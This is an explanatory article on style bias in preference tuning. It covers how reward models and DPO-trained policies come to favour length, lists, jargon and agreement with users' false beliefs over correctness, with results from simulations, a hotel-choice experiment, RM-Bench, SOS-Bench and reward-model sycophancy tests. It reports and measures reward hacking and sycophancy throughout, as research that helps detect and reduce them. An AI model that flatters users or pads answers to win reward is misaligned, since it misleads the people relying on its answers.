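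### More data and the harm it leaves in place

The formula for the weights depends on averages over the whole population of pairs and does not include the sample size. Collecting more pairs of the same kind gives more precise estimates of those averages, which brings the policy closer to the weight on style that the formula gives.

Moya and colleagues derive a bound on the error after deployment. One part of the bound shrinks roughly with the inverse square root of the number of preference pairs, so halving it takes four times as many pairs. The other part, which more data can't reduce, is the gap between the best weights for deployment and the weights that unlimited training data would give.

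The remaining gap may do no harm at all. If the quality differences stay as they were in training, the change in the policy's performance is approximately

(β/2) d_s × (μ_s in deployment − μ_s in training)

The policy's reliance on style does no harm as long as the style gap between better and worse answers stays the same as in training. If the gap disappears, style no longer favours either answer but still adds noise to every comparison. If it reverses, style pushes the policy towards the worse answer as strongly as it used to push it towards the better one. For code, Moya and colleagues imagine a model trained on pairs in which the verbose solutions are the correct ones, then used on beginners' programs, where the incorrect solutions are verbose too.

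The table shows the size of the effect in the noisy example. It gives the percentage of new pairs in which the policy scores the better answer higher, assuming normally distributed differences. The last column is for a policy that measures quality with the same noise but gives no weight to style.

| Noise variance | Same correlation (0.5) | Correlation removed | Correlation reversed (−0.5) | No weight on style |
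|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 77 | 72 | 67 | 75 |
| 3 | 72 | 62 | 50 | 67 |

While the correlation holds, the policy that uses style is more accurate, by five points in the last row, so it would score higher on the usual held-out pairs. If the correlation reverses, that policy does no better than chance, while the one that ignores style still gets two out of three pairs right.

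In a linear simulation by Moya and colleagues, as the training set grew from 200 to 50,000 pairs, accuracy rose mildly on pairs like those in training but levelled off just below chance on pairs with the sign of the style features flipped. The listed settings make this puzzling, because they draw the labels from the quality features alone. If the model saw those features exactly, the formula would give style no weight and the flip would not lower accuracy. Presumably the simulation also tied style to the labels in some way not listed.

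### From a weight to a habit

Choosing between two given answers is not the same as writing one. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a preference in the reward shows up in what a policy writes. Their subject is agreement with a user's false belief, but the result holds for any behaviour g that one can score in an answer, such as its length or whether it has headings. With β as the strength of the KL penalty (they use the inverse), light training changes the average of g by approximately

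(1/β) × Cov(g, r)

where the covariance is over the answers that the original policy would write to the same prompt. A behaviour spreads if it is more common among high-reward answers.

A small preference in the reward can have a large effect on the policy. Suppose half of a policy's answers have headings, and headings raise the reward by 0.2 and are unrelated to anything else the reward measures. With a β of 1, training to the optimum raises the share with headings from 50 to 55 per cent. With the same reward and a β of 0.1, the share rises to 88 per cent. Best-of-N sampling also spreads whatever is common among the top-scoring answers, and the effect grows with N. Shapira and colleagues conclude that optimization amplifies a bias but doesn't create it, so they look for its source in the learned reward and the labels it was trained on.

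The effect also depends on how often the original policy shows the behaviour. For a behaviour that is either present or absent, the change is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is its original frequency, so a policy that almost never endorses a false belief on some topic gives the reward little to amplify. The direction of the change can even reverse as training gets stronger, because weakening the KL penalty gives more weight to a few rare answers with extremely high rewards.

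The covariance between reward and style doesn't show whether the reward depends on style itself or on something that accompanies it. If the reward measures only quality, and longer answers happen to be better, training rightly makes answers longer. Longer answers after preference tuning therefore don't by themselves show that a model has learned a length shortcut.

A policy that writes its own answers can cause the shift in style that Moya and colleagues treat as imposed on a finished policy from outside. Headings may have correlated with careful work in the training pairs because careful writers used them, but a policy can add headings without taking any more care. The more it does so, the less headings indicate about the quality of its answers, and a reward model that relied on them will misjudge the answers the policy now produces.

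### A neural network and a choice of hotels

Moya and colleagues also tested whether the same thing happens in models that don't have a fixed list of features. They gave each simulated answer a hidden quality and generated the labels from that quality alone. Ten quality features were noisy measures of it, ten style features were correlated with it, and another feature served as a shortcut. A frozen random network mixed all these features into a single input, and they trained a small neural network on 50,000 pairs to score answers.

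Accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher on pairs where style and quality agreed than on pairs where they conflicted. On a test with the correlation reversed, the network got about 25 per cent of pairs right, so relying on style led it to the wrong answer most of the time. Accuracy on this test stayed flat as the training set grew from 2,000 to 128,000 pairs.

Since the labels contained no preference for style, the experiment looks like an extreme case of a model relying on style because quality is hard to measure directly. The settings list a noise level of 1.0 for the quality features, a noise level of 0.15 for the shortcut, and a strength of 6.0 for the link between the shortcut and quality. If the shortcut equals six times the quality plus that noise, it measures quality about 40 times as precisely as any single quality feature and about 13 times as precisely as the average of all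 ten. A sensible learner would therefore make little use of the quality features. The result shows that labels free of style preference don't prevent a neural network from relying on style, but real stylistic features are unlikely to be this informative about quality.

For their language model test, Moya and colleagues used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from Meta. Each prompt describes two invented hotels and asks which is better for the user. Price, distance to the destination, star rating and amenities determine the true utility. Seven other attributes, including street number, building age, lobby size and number of employees, have no effect on it. In the 5,000 training pairs, these attributes had a correlation of 0.99 with utility, and the hotel with the higher utility was always the chosen one. The researchers ran DPO for one pass and then tested the model on 2,000 pairs of each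 kind.

| Irrelevant attributes in the test | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Correlated with utility, as in training | 92.25 |
| Unrelated to utility | 74.00 |
| Correlation reversed | 64.20 |

The model's accuracy fell by 28 points when the irrelevant attributes' link to the better hotel was reversed, even though the relevant attributes were as informative as before. It still did better than guessing, so it had also learned something about price and distance. Part of the remaining error came from a bias towards the second option rather than from style. In the reversed test, the model was right 73 per cent of the time when the second hotel was better and 56 per cent when the first was.

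By the formula, training on labels that follow utility exactly should give the irrelevant attributes no weight. The model gave them weight anyway, for several reasons. A model with a billion parameters has to weigh nightly price, distance and star rating from a paragraph of prose, so its estimate of utility is bound to be rough. With a correlation of 0.99, even a slight error is enough to shift most of the weight to the other attributes. The same correlation makes the late correction very slow, and one pass in batches of eight pairs gives only 625 updates. Some of these attributes also matter to real travellers, so the model may have preferred recently renovated hotels from the start.

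In their October 2026 follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues changed the task so that each hotel's utility also includes a fixed noise term. If the hotel's description doesn't reveal that term, the seven irrelevant attributes contain information about utility that price, distance and stars lack. Relying on those attributes is then the best strategy in training, so no amount of further training would remove the reliance.

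Results were less uniform in an independent comparison by researchers at Scale Labs. They tested supervised fine-tuning, DPO and a related method called KTO on synthetic tasks in mathematical reasoning, instruction following and answering questions from documents, with a spurious correlation of either 10 or 90 per cent. Models often, but not always, did worse at 90 per cent. That would be expected if the damage depends on how visible quality is and on whether the correlation breaks, but the comparison wasn't designed to test that explanation.

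### How far the derivation reaches

The closed formula is accurate only for small margins. Replacing the sigmoid with a straight line causes an error of less than 0.02 for margins up to 1 and up to 0.12 for margins up to 2. At a margin of 1, the model assigns its ranking a probability of 73 per cent. For margins above 2, the formula understates the weights. In their linear experiments, Moya and colleagues corrected this by replacing the constant 1/4 with the average slope of the sigmoid at the trained weights. The correction rescales all the weights by the same factor, so the predicted balance between style and quality does not change.

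Assuming a fixed list of features is the larger simplification. Training can change how a language model represents quality, so the noise in the noisy example can shrink. The companion post gives two reasons to expect the simple picture to be roughly right for light fine-tuning. Models often seem to represent features as directions in their internal activations, and reweighting existing features is probably the easiest way to lower the loss. These reasons don't prove that the result carries over. The neural-network and hotel experiments support the general pattern, but nobody can use the formula to predict a real model's weight on length.

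All of these experiments also use invented data or correlations that the researchers added, because measuring reliance on style requires knowing which features are irrelevant and being able to reverse them. Moya and colleagues test their remedy, which adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in style, under the same controlled conditions, and in the October paper they still list natural preference data as future work. The theory explains how preference training can reward style even when the raters don't. How often this happens in practice depends on how closely style follows quality in real preference pairs and how well the model can detect quality directly, both of which are inputs to the formula.

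## Tests for reliance on style

A developer can measure how well style predicts the labels in a preference dataset without reading the answers. The simplest test is to choose one stylistic feature, predict that the answer with more of it is the chosen one, and count the correct predictions. If the longer answer won 620 of 1,000 pairs, length predicts the label with an accuracy of 0.62. An accuracy of 0.5 means that the rule gives no information about the label. An accuracy of 0.38 is as informative as 0.62, since a model can learn to prefer short answers just as easily.

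### Predictors blind to content

The same test works with several features at once. In *Style over Substance*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026) applied it to EmoPrefer, a dataset in which people watched a video clip and picked the more accurate of two machine-written descriptions of the emotions in it. In principle, predicting these choices requires checking the descriptions against the video. Yang and colleagues fitted a logistic regression whose only inputs were the lengths of the two descriptions and which generator wrote each one.

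The table compares this regression with two fine-tuned models of 7 billion parameters. The scores are weighted F1, which combines precision and recall and is close to percentage accuracy on this data. Guessing scores about 50.

| Predictor | All 1,625 pairs | 310 pairs of similar length | 552 pairs against the stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length only | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Generator only | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
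| Length and generator | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Fine-tuned model, text only | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Fine-tuned model, text, video and audio | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |

The regression does about as well as the model that receives the clip as input. The fine-tuned models had no labels showing which generator wrote each text, but they could infer this, because a simple word-frequency classifier identified the right one of seven generators 99.5 per cent of the time. Every pair compared two different generators, whose win rates ranged from 32 to 79 per cent. Matching the lengths hardly changed the scores, so a dataset balanced for length can still contain a strong shortcut.

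The regression scored only 9.8 in the last column largely because of how that column's pairs were selected. In all of them, the human label went against the generator with the better record, so always choosing the better record would score zero, and the regression had learned roughly that rule. The fine-tuned models' results are more informative, because these models had the descriptions as input and still did worse than guessing. Across the versions that Yang and colleagues trained, the models chose the generator with the better record on 63 to 80 per cent of these pairs.

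Even a perfect judge would not score 100 in that column, because only one person labelled each pair and mistakes are more common among the pairs that contradict a pattern. Suppose the generator with the better record wrote the better description in 75 per cent of pairs, and annotators mislabelled 20 per cent of pairs at random. The labels would then contradict the stereotype in 35 per cent of pairs, about the share in EmoPrefer. A perfect judge would agree with only 57 per cent of those labels, which is still far more than the trained models manage.

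If some generators describe emotions better than others, labels that favor those generators partly reflect quality as well as style. Yang and colleagues tried to separate the two by training a reward model with one component that could not correlate with length or with the generators' records. For the text model, this component scored 50.5, no better than chance, though they note that the procedure may also have removed real signs of quality. They conclude that a model can reach the usual score on EmoPrefer without checking the video, but they don't claim that the annotators chose based on style.

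A content-blind predictor therefore measures how well shortcuts can predict the preferences in a dataset, but not which shortcuts a given model learns. A result of 1/2 does not rule out shortcuts either. If responses with lists are preferred for cooking questions and rejected for poems, a predictor that counts lists across the whole dataset may do no better than chance, while a model that recognises the topic can use both patterns.

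### Rewriting an answer twice

You can test a particular reward model by changing one feature of an answer and seeing whether the score changes. This requires a counterfactual pair, two versions of an answer that differ only in that feature. The easy way to get one is to ask a language model for a rewrite, but language models tend to tidy up other things too.

In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) found a way to cancel much of this error. They demonstrated it on film reviews that start with a vowel, a property that should not matter to any reward model. They added typos only to these reviews, then asked GPT-4o to rewrite each one to start with a consonant. GPT-4o also corrected the typos. One review's score rose from −7.6 to −5.6 after the rewrite, so a direct comparison suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points.

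The remedy is to rewrite the rewrite. GPT-4o put the vowel back at the start of the same review, and the new version, now also free of typos, scored −5.6:

one rewrite: r(original) − r(rewrite) = −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0

two rewrites: r(rewrite of the rewrite) − r(rewrite) = −5.6 − (−5.6) = 0

Both texts in the second comparison have been through the rewriter, so any unintended changes it tends to make affect both equally. If an answer lacks the feature, the procedure adds it and then removes it. Averaging the differences over many answers gives the estimated effect of the feature on the reward. As Reber and colleagues raised the share of misspelled words, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero, while the single-rewrite estimate fell further below zero, as did a naive comparison of average rewards with and without the feature.

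For several leading reward models of the time, the naive comparison gave much larger effects for length than RATE did. The researchers suggest that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artefact of naive measurement. They also compared a reward model designed to remove several biases, including length bias, with the model it was meant to improve on. The improvement on length was smaller by RATE's estimate than it had seemed.

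That suggestion needs qualification. Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased if the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and add to the reward separately from everything else. The first condition is doubtful for length, since shortening an answer tends to drop facts and lengthening it tends to add padding. The estimate then mostly measures how much a reward model rewards GPT-4o's padding. The naive comparison includes the effect of whatever the longer answers in the data contained, so a small effect in one and a large effect in the other can both be correct.

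Counterfactual pairs have become a standard way to look for biases in reward models. They are affordable, at about $60 for rewriting 25,000 reviews twice. They test only the reward model, and Reber and colleagues leave open how its sensitivity to style carries over to a language model trained against it.

### Adjusting rankings for style

Rewriting comes too late for votes that people have already cast. Chatbot Arena instead adjusts for style in the statistics. Its ranking comes from the Bradley-Terry formula, with one strength θ for each language model in place of a score for each answer. Style control adds a term for the difference s in style between the two replies:

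P(A beats B) = sigmoid(θ_A − θ_B + γ · s)

The regression estimates γ, the effect of style on the vote, together with each model's strength θ. Ranking the models by θ then compares them as if their replies had the same style. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this adjustment for length and Markdown formatting (headings, lists and bold type), after people wondered why the small model GPT-4o-mini ranked so high and Claude so low. The adjustment moved GPT-4o-mini down and Claude up.

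AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which an LLM judge compares a model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model. For its length-controlled version, Dubois and colleagues (2024) fit a regression to the judge's verdicts with a term for the difference in length between the two answers, then report the win rate that the regression predicts when that difference is zero.

LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* later added controls for the number of emojis and five levels of sentiment, from very negative to very positive, after recent models had become more emotionally expressive. LMArena said it would extend the new control to every category of the leaderboard. Such a regression adjusts only for the features it includes, so a style that spreads among new models can raise their rank until it is added to the regression.

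The adjustment can also remove too much. Suppose A beats B in 65 per cent of votes, a gap of 0.6, and A's replies are always one unit longer. If comparisons among the other models give an effect of 0.4 per unit, the adjusted gap is 0.2, and A should win only 55 per cent of votes at equal length. But if half of that 0.4 came from useful content in the longer replies, the fair gap is 0.4 and the fair win rate is 60 per cent. The regression cannot distinguish the two cases, because it has no measure of usefulness apart from the votes. The site's operator, now called Arena, acknowledges the same problem for sentiment, since positive replies may simply be better.

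Style control also leaves the votes unchanged, so a reward model trained on the raw votes will learn the same preference for length even if the leaderboard corrects for it.

### Crossing style with correctness

A benchmark can avoid much of this guesswork by deciding in advance which answers are correct and then varying their style. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is the clearest example. Each of its 1,327 prompts has a correct and an incorrect answer, usually both from GPT-4o so that differences between generators don't reveal which is correct. Each answer comes in three styles: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown. Pairing every correct version with every incorrect one gives a reward model nine comparisons per prompt. In three the styles match, in three the correct answer is more elaborate, and in three the incorrect answer is more elaborate.

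For one prompt, a correct sentence about Schrödinger's cat and an incorrect one differ by a single word. One model gave a reward of 4.48 to the correct sentence, which mentions quantum superposition, and 4.47 to the incorrect one, which has "entanglement" instead of "superposition". When the incorrect sentence also had a closing phrase about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, its reward rose to 4.66.

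Liu and colleagues tested nearly 40 reward models. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that four of them got right. Random guessing would get 50%.

| Reward model | Correct answer more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer more elaborate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 81.0 | 71.4 | 56.1 |
| BTRM Qwen2 7B | 90.7 | 69.7 | 34.5 |
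| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct | 57.5 | 67.6 | 69.4 |

Skywork had the highest average, but when the wrong answer was the more elaborate one, it picked that answer more than half the time. It was right in only 28.4 per cent of these comparisons in mathematics and 30.7 per cent in code.

Liu and colleagues use the last column, which they call hard accuracy, to measure resistance to style, but that column is not enough on its own. SOLAR has the highest hard accuracy in the table but does worse when the correct answer is the elaborate one, so it seems to score plain answers higher. A reward model that ignored style would have the same accuracy in all three columns. The gap between the first and last columns measures reliance on style, and the middle column measures how well the model detects errors when style can't help.

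The design tests only length and Markdown, not flattery or confident wording. The styles also differ in content, since detailed chat answers with Markdown average more than 400 tokens and concise ones about 40. The results date from 2024, so they describe the reward models of that period.

Liu and colleagues tested whether the scores predict how a tuned model performs, using four reward models from one family, each with a policy trained on the same data. Policies whose reward models had higher hard accuracy on chat prompts lost less of their benchmark score when style control was applied. Across tests of mathematics, code and safety, the correlation between reward model and policy performance was 0.55 (p = 0.07). Four reward models are too few to settle the question.

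*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) compared reward models' benchmark scores with their results in use. For most of the benchmark's 1,865 prompts, a reward model must pick the one correct answer out of four. Across 113 reward models, the score had a correlation of 0.87 with the results of best-of-16 sampling. It predicted the results of reinforcement learning much less well. Reward models scoring from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies, while some of the top scorers did badly because they came from a different base model than the policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported that, among top reward models, higher scores on the first RewardBench were associated with worse results after training.

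RewardBench 2 does not vary style systematically, so a high score doesn't rule out reliance on style. The closest it comes to a style test is a set of 102 prompts with several equally good answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". To do well, a reward model must score every correct answer above every wrong one, and the gap between the two groups must be larger than the spread among the correct answers. This catches arbitrary preferences that an ordinary accuracy score would miss. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026) tested LLM judges on RM-Bench and RewardBench 2, but dropped these prompts because its judges had to choose a single best answer.

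### Finding shortcuts that nobody listed

Every test so far requires someone to name the feature first. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates this step for text classifiers. GPT-4o reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, such as "more than three bullet points", each written as a line of code that returns true or false. The code runs on the whole dataset, and *UNMASK* keeps a pattern if it predicts a label in one part of the data and again in a held-out part. A second stage removes these patterns from individual examples without changing their meaning, then measures whether the trained classifier's prediction changes.

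The second stage matters because a model may not learn a correlation that exists in the data. On a dataset of sentence pairs that either agree, contradict each other or do neither, 625 proposals yielded ten patterns. The language model BERT relied on nine of them and its successor RoBERTa on six. Neither relied significantly on the pattern with the strongest link to a label, in which one sentence contains a word like "always" and the other a word like "never". That pattern is rare, though, and the test had only 27 examples of it.

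Ravuru and Srivastava also ran the first stage on RewardBench 2 and found that the benchmark has surface patterns of its own. In the part that tests whether answers stay on topic, 82 per cent of answers over 300 words were wrong. The reported odds ratio of 6.39 implies about 42 per cent for shorter answers. A reward model that gave long answers lower scores would gain points there even if it could not detect off-topic answers. In the part on factual accuracy, Markdown headings were associated with correct answers. In the part on precise instructions, none of 95 proposed patterns predicted the label.

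Some of these patterns are part of a good answer. Apologetic wording, for example, strongly predicted the right answer on safety prompts, where a polite refusal is often appropriate. Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model relies on the patterns, so the results describe only the benchmark.

Patterns written as code also can't capture everything, since condescension is much harder to detect with code than bullet points are. Other methods look for features inside the model instead. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) uses a network that breaks a reward model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. GPT-4o then reads the texts that activate each feature and describes the feature. *From Weights to Words* (2026) likewise aims to express what a preference model has inferred, using plain language that people can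 edit.

Such descriptions can reveal a preference that nobody would have thought to test for, but they don't show whether it is spurious. GPT-4o described one feature that correlated with human preferences as responding to structured, analytical content about calculations, programming or mathematical reasoning. A reward model that uses this feature may be rewarding sound reasoning or only the appearance of it. To find out, researchers would still have to test the model on well-structured answers that are wrong.

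### Comparing judged gains with measured ones

The most direct check on a finished policy is to compare its gains on tests with known answers to its gains in a judge's scores. *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024; presented at ICLR 2025) introduced SOS-Bench for this purpose. It combines 19 existing benchmarks, which together contain about 152,000 questions with known answers, and groups them into world knowledge, instruction following and safety. The judge's scores came from Arena-Hard-Auto, in which an LLM compares a model's answers to 500 prompts with those of an older version of GPT-4.

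They took three versions of Llama 3 8B, each supervised fine-tuned on a different dataset, and compared each with a copy also trained with DPO on UltraFeedback. The table shows the change in points from adding DPO.

| Fine-tuning dataset | World knowledge | Instruction following | Safety | Arena-Hard-Auto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | −1.0 | +0.7 | +0.4 | +8.1 |
| Magpie | −1.8 | +1.9 | +5.0 | +22.8 |
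| UltraChat | −1.8 | −2.0 | +0.6 | +4.6 |

The Magpie model's win rate with the judge rose from 18 to 41 per cent, while its knowledge score fell. The changes in instruction following are all smaller than the margin of error, which is about 3.5 points on each score. Feuer and colleagues conclude that judges' preferences do not correlate with any of the three measures. The results for knowledge and instruction following fit that conclusion better than those for safety, which rose in every case and rose most where the judge's preference was strongest.

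One study tested what affected the judge's scores by altering the best-scoring model's answers and rerunning the benchmark. Rewriting the answers in an obnoxious, sarcastic tone cut the score by 96 per cent, and condensing them as much as possible cut it by 63 per cent. Changing one important fact in each answer, for instance from "always" to "never", cut it by only 13 per cent. The sizes of these changes are hard to compare, because the sarcasm ran through the whole answer and the error was in one place. Still, a reader relying on the answer would presumably penalize the false fact more than the judge did.

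The researchers also asked four LLM judges to rate style, completeness, correctness, safety and conciseness alongside the overall verdict. Across the models compared, the style rating had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall score, against 0.88 for correctness and 0.11 for conciseness. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because each judge gave all its ratings at once and its style rating may have simply reflected its general impression. The altered answers are better evidence because the researchers controlled what changed.

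Part of the disagreement comes from people rather than from LLM judges. Among eight leading models of the time, Arena-Hard-Auto had a correlation of 0.81 with the human votes in Chatbot Arena, but only 0.51 with LiveBench and 0.40 with HELM, two collections of tests with known answers. The human votes had correlations of only 0.65 and 0.68 with the same two collections. Some of that gap is expected, since people ask chatbots for many things that an answer key doesn't cover. A model that improves according to judges but not on SOS-Bench may therefore be giving better answers of a kind that SOS-Bench doesn't test.

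Feuer and colleagues caution that they studied one judged benchmark, and that another judge or prompt might behave differently. They also tested DPO with one preference dataset and small models from 2024, and models trained with some other methods lost less knowledge than those trained with DPO. The practice they criticise was still in use in 2026, when the Rufus-Air team reported gains from RLHF on Arena-Hard v2 based on an LLM judge's decisions. A win rate from such a judge does not measure whether more of the answers were correct. For mathematics or code, a developer can check this by running a test with an answer key before and after preference training.

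## Style bias in human labels, reward models and tuned models

A tuned model may turn everything into a list because its raters like lists, because the reward model exaggerated a mild preference for them, or because optimization pushed a modest reward for them too far. Telling these causes apart requires measuring the preference for lists at every step from the human labels to the tuned model.

### What the labels favour

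*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that in about 50,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, 38.8 per cent of winning answers contained a list, against 31.7 per cent of losing ones. For bold type, the figures were 7.6 and 4.5 per cent. When GPT-4 was the judge on AlpacaEval, the gap for bold type was wider, at 42.8 against 16.8 per cent. The two collections contain different prompts and answers, so these figures don't cleanly compare GPT-4 with human judges. GPT-4's labels in UltraFeedback lean less towards formatting. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because GPT-4 graded instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately, and the average grade decided the label.

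Written principles don't reliably keep a bias out of an LLM judge's labels. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward with one readable weight per behaviour, fitted to labels from the model Gemma. The constitution that Anthropic wrote for its model Claude guided Gemma's labelling and explicitly discourages sycophancy, yet the fitted weight on sycophancy was positive. Gemma's labels may have favoured sycophancy itself, or they may have favoured something that tends to accompany it but wasn't on the list of behaviours.

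Many open reward models are trained on Skywork, a collection that merges several preference datasets. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 of its answer pairs. When only one of the two answers was a list, it was chosen 65.5 per cent of the time, and when only one used technical jargon, it was chosen 54.4 per cent of the time. The paper treats these labels as human choices, although one of the merged datasets, OffsetBias, consists of wrong answers that its makers wrote to look good.

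### Reward models compared with people

A reward model trained on such data could learn to favor lists themselves or whatever comes with them. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this with counterfactual pairs for five features: length, structure (mostly lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they had GPT-4o produce two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, using the double-rewrite method. Three people judged every pair. Four reward models trained on Skywork, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, scored both versions, and three LLM judges picked one.

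Let m be 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise, and let h be the same for the majority of the people. Over N pairs,

skew = (1/N) Σ m

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |m − h|

Skew is how often the model prefers the response with the feature, and miscalibration is how often it disagrees with the human majority. A good reward model would have zero miscalibration and the same skew as people, which need not be 50 per cent.

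The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 per cent of pairs. They chose the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time, while people chose it 33.7 per cent of the time. For jargon, the rates were 47.5 and 20.9 per cent. The reward models were thus nearly indifferent to jargon, so their error was more a failure to penalise it than a preference for it. Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the reward models.

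People and reward models agreed most on structure. Both picked the structured version about nine times in ten, and they disagreed on 12.6 per cent of pairs. Much of this agreement could come from the fact that both strongly favour lists, since two judges who each picked the list at random 89.5 per cent of the time would disagree on only 19 per cent of pairs. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the reward models can tell when a list helps.

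The reward models chose the sycophantic version slightly less often than people, who chose it about half the time. The LLM judges chose it 75 to 85 per cent of the time. A developer who replaces human raters with an LLM judge could therefore introduce a bias that the human labels didn't have.

The human labels for length and sycophancy are unreliable. The published agreement rates imply that all three raters agreed on only 14 of the 89 length pairs with a clear majority, and on 19 of the 85 for sycophancy. Three people choosing at random would all agree a quarter of the time. No reward model could match such inconsistent labels pair by pair, so some of the 39.4 per cent is noise among the raters. The average dislike of longer versions is more certain, because they won only 30 of the 89 votes. The raters for vagueness were three of the paper's authors, who knew what the study was about.

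Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances in their training data, but their results show more clearly that the models differ from people than that they amplify preferences in the labels. The rate of preference for lists rises from 65.5 per cent in the training labels to 89.5 per cent in the reward models, but it rises about as much for people when the two answers differ in little else. The rate for jargon falls. The training pairs still matter. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) reweighted the Skywork pairs without changing any label, and a reward model gained 14.2 points on the RM-Bench comparisons in which the wrong answer is more elaborate.

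### Newer reward models

Developers have known about length bias for years, and some now select their training data to avoid it. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested four recent reward models near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and an older one based on DeBERTa, a small language model.

To test for length bias, Fein and colleagues used school maths problems, where a correct answer stays correct however long it is. Each reward model scored a wrong answer against a correct one of ordinary length, about 170 words, and then against a correct one padded to about 480 words. The DeBERTa model did better when the correct answer was padded. Several newer models did worse, which Fein and colleagues attribute to overcorrection. It is reasonable to penalise a 480-word answer to a school problem, but the penalty was large enough that some wrong answers scored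 higher than correct ones.

Accuracy fell for all five models, by an average of 22.6 per cent, when the correct answer began with an admission of uncertainty. Given the same wrong answer with and without such an admission, every model preferred the version without it, which is backwards if the answer is supposed to show readers how far to trust it.

The sycophancy test used only questions that the reward model got right when the user suggested no answer. The test then added a suggested answer to the user's message. Ideally, the model would agree with 0 per cent of wrong suggestions and 100 per cent of right ones.

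| Reward model | Agreement with a wrong suggestion (%) | Agreement with a right suggestion (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63.3 | 60.2 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 58.3 | 99.6 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 43.1 | 84.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 30.8 | 89.3 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 23.7 | 95.9 |

The two Skywork-Qwen models went through the same training pipeline, and the larger one followed wrong suggestions much less often, as one would expect if a model relies on agreement when it can't judge correctness well. Capability doesn't explain all the differences between models, however, since the AllenAI and Skywork-Llama models have the same size and come from the same family, yet their rates are 58 and 31 per cent.

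Fein and colleagues also tested whether reward models prefer the style of particular language models. For each of 4,800 answers, they measured how probable the text was under one language model and subtracted the median for nine others. A high result means that the text is more typical of that model than of the others. Rewards correlated with this measure in all five reward models, with an average strength of only about 0.1. For individual language models, the strength reached 0.2 to 0.4, which corresponds to 4 to 16 per cent of the variance in how the reward model ranks answers. The analysis doesn't hold quality fixed, so part of the correlation may reflect better answers from some models.

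### Pairs that break the rule

If a reward model has learned "longer is better", pairs in which the shorter answer won should be hard for it, and it may have to learn them one by one. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured this. They trained the same small reward model 25 times on different subsets of the data, so that each pair was present in 20 runs and absent from 5. The memorisation of a pair is

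P(correct ranking, pair in training) − P(correct ranking, pair held out)

A value near zero means that training on the pair made no difference, while a value near one means that the reward model ranks the pair correctly only if it was trained on it.

One of the two datasets was PRISM, in which people from 75 countries rated answers from 21 language models. Its most memorised group included pairs in which the chosen answer was very brief, sometimes a single word. Reward models correctly ranked unseen pairs in which the longer or more complex answer won, but memorised many of the exceptions. They also generalised to pairs in which the winning answer did what the user asked, but had to memorise cases in which a refusal won.

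In PRISM, the identity of the language model that wrote each answer was also among the strongest predictors of memorisation. The reward models learned to score answers from popular generators highly, and memorised pairs in which the answer from a less popular one won. People also preferred the popular generators on average, so this preference contains real information about quality, but it won't transfer to a generator that wasn't in the data.

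Verhoeven and colleagues also found that reward models memorise easy pairs, those in which the user strongly preferred one answer, when memorising close calls would be more useful. The training objective partly explains this for PRISM, because it uses the strength of the preference. But they saw the same pattern in the second dataset, where the reward model isn't given that strength directly. All these results are associations between features of a pair and how well the model ranks it, so they don't establish what the reward model computes internally.

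### More data and larger models

With more training, a reward model that memorises exceptions to a stylistic rule might learn a better rule instead. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on up to 15 million pairs of answers from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, where users' votes determined the preferred answer. Very early in training, a model ranked 82 per cent of pairs correctly when the longer answer had won, but only 57 per cent when the shorter one had. The first figure then stayed about level, while the second rose with the logarithm of the number of training pairs. The model's choices also became less correlated with length and Markdown formatting as training continued, and these correlations were lower in larger models.

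This seems to conflict with the experiments of Moya and colleagues, in which more pairs did not reduce reliance on style. But the StackExchange models saw each pair only once, so more pairs also meant more training steps to correct the excess weight they put on style early in training. The larger models were presumably also better at detecting quality.

The data also differed. Almost no pairs in the hotel experiment contradicted the shortcut, whereas StackExchange contains many short answers that won. The claim that more data doesn't help is therefore fair for a model that has finished learning from data with few exceptions to the shortcut, but not for one that is still learning from data with many.

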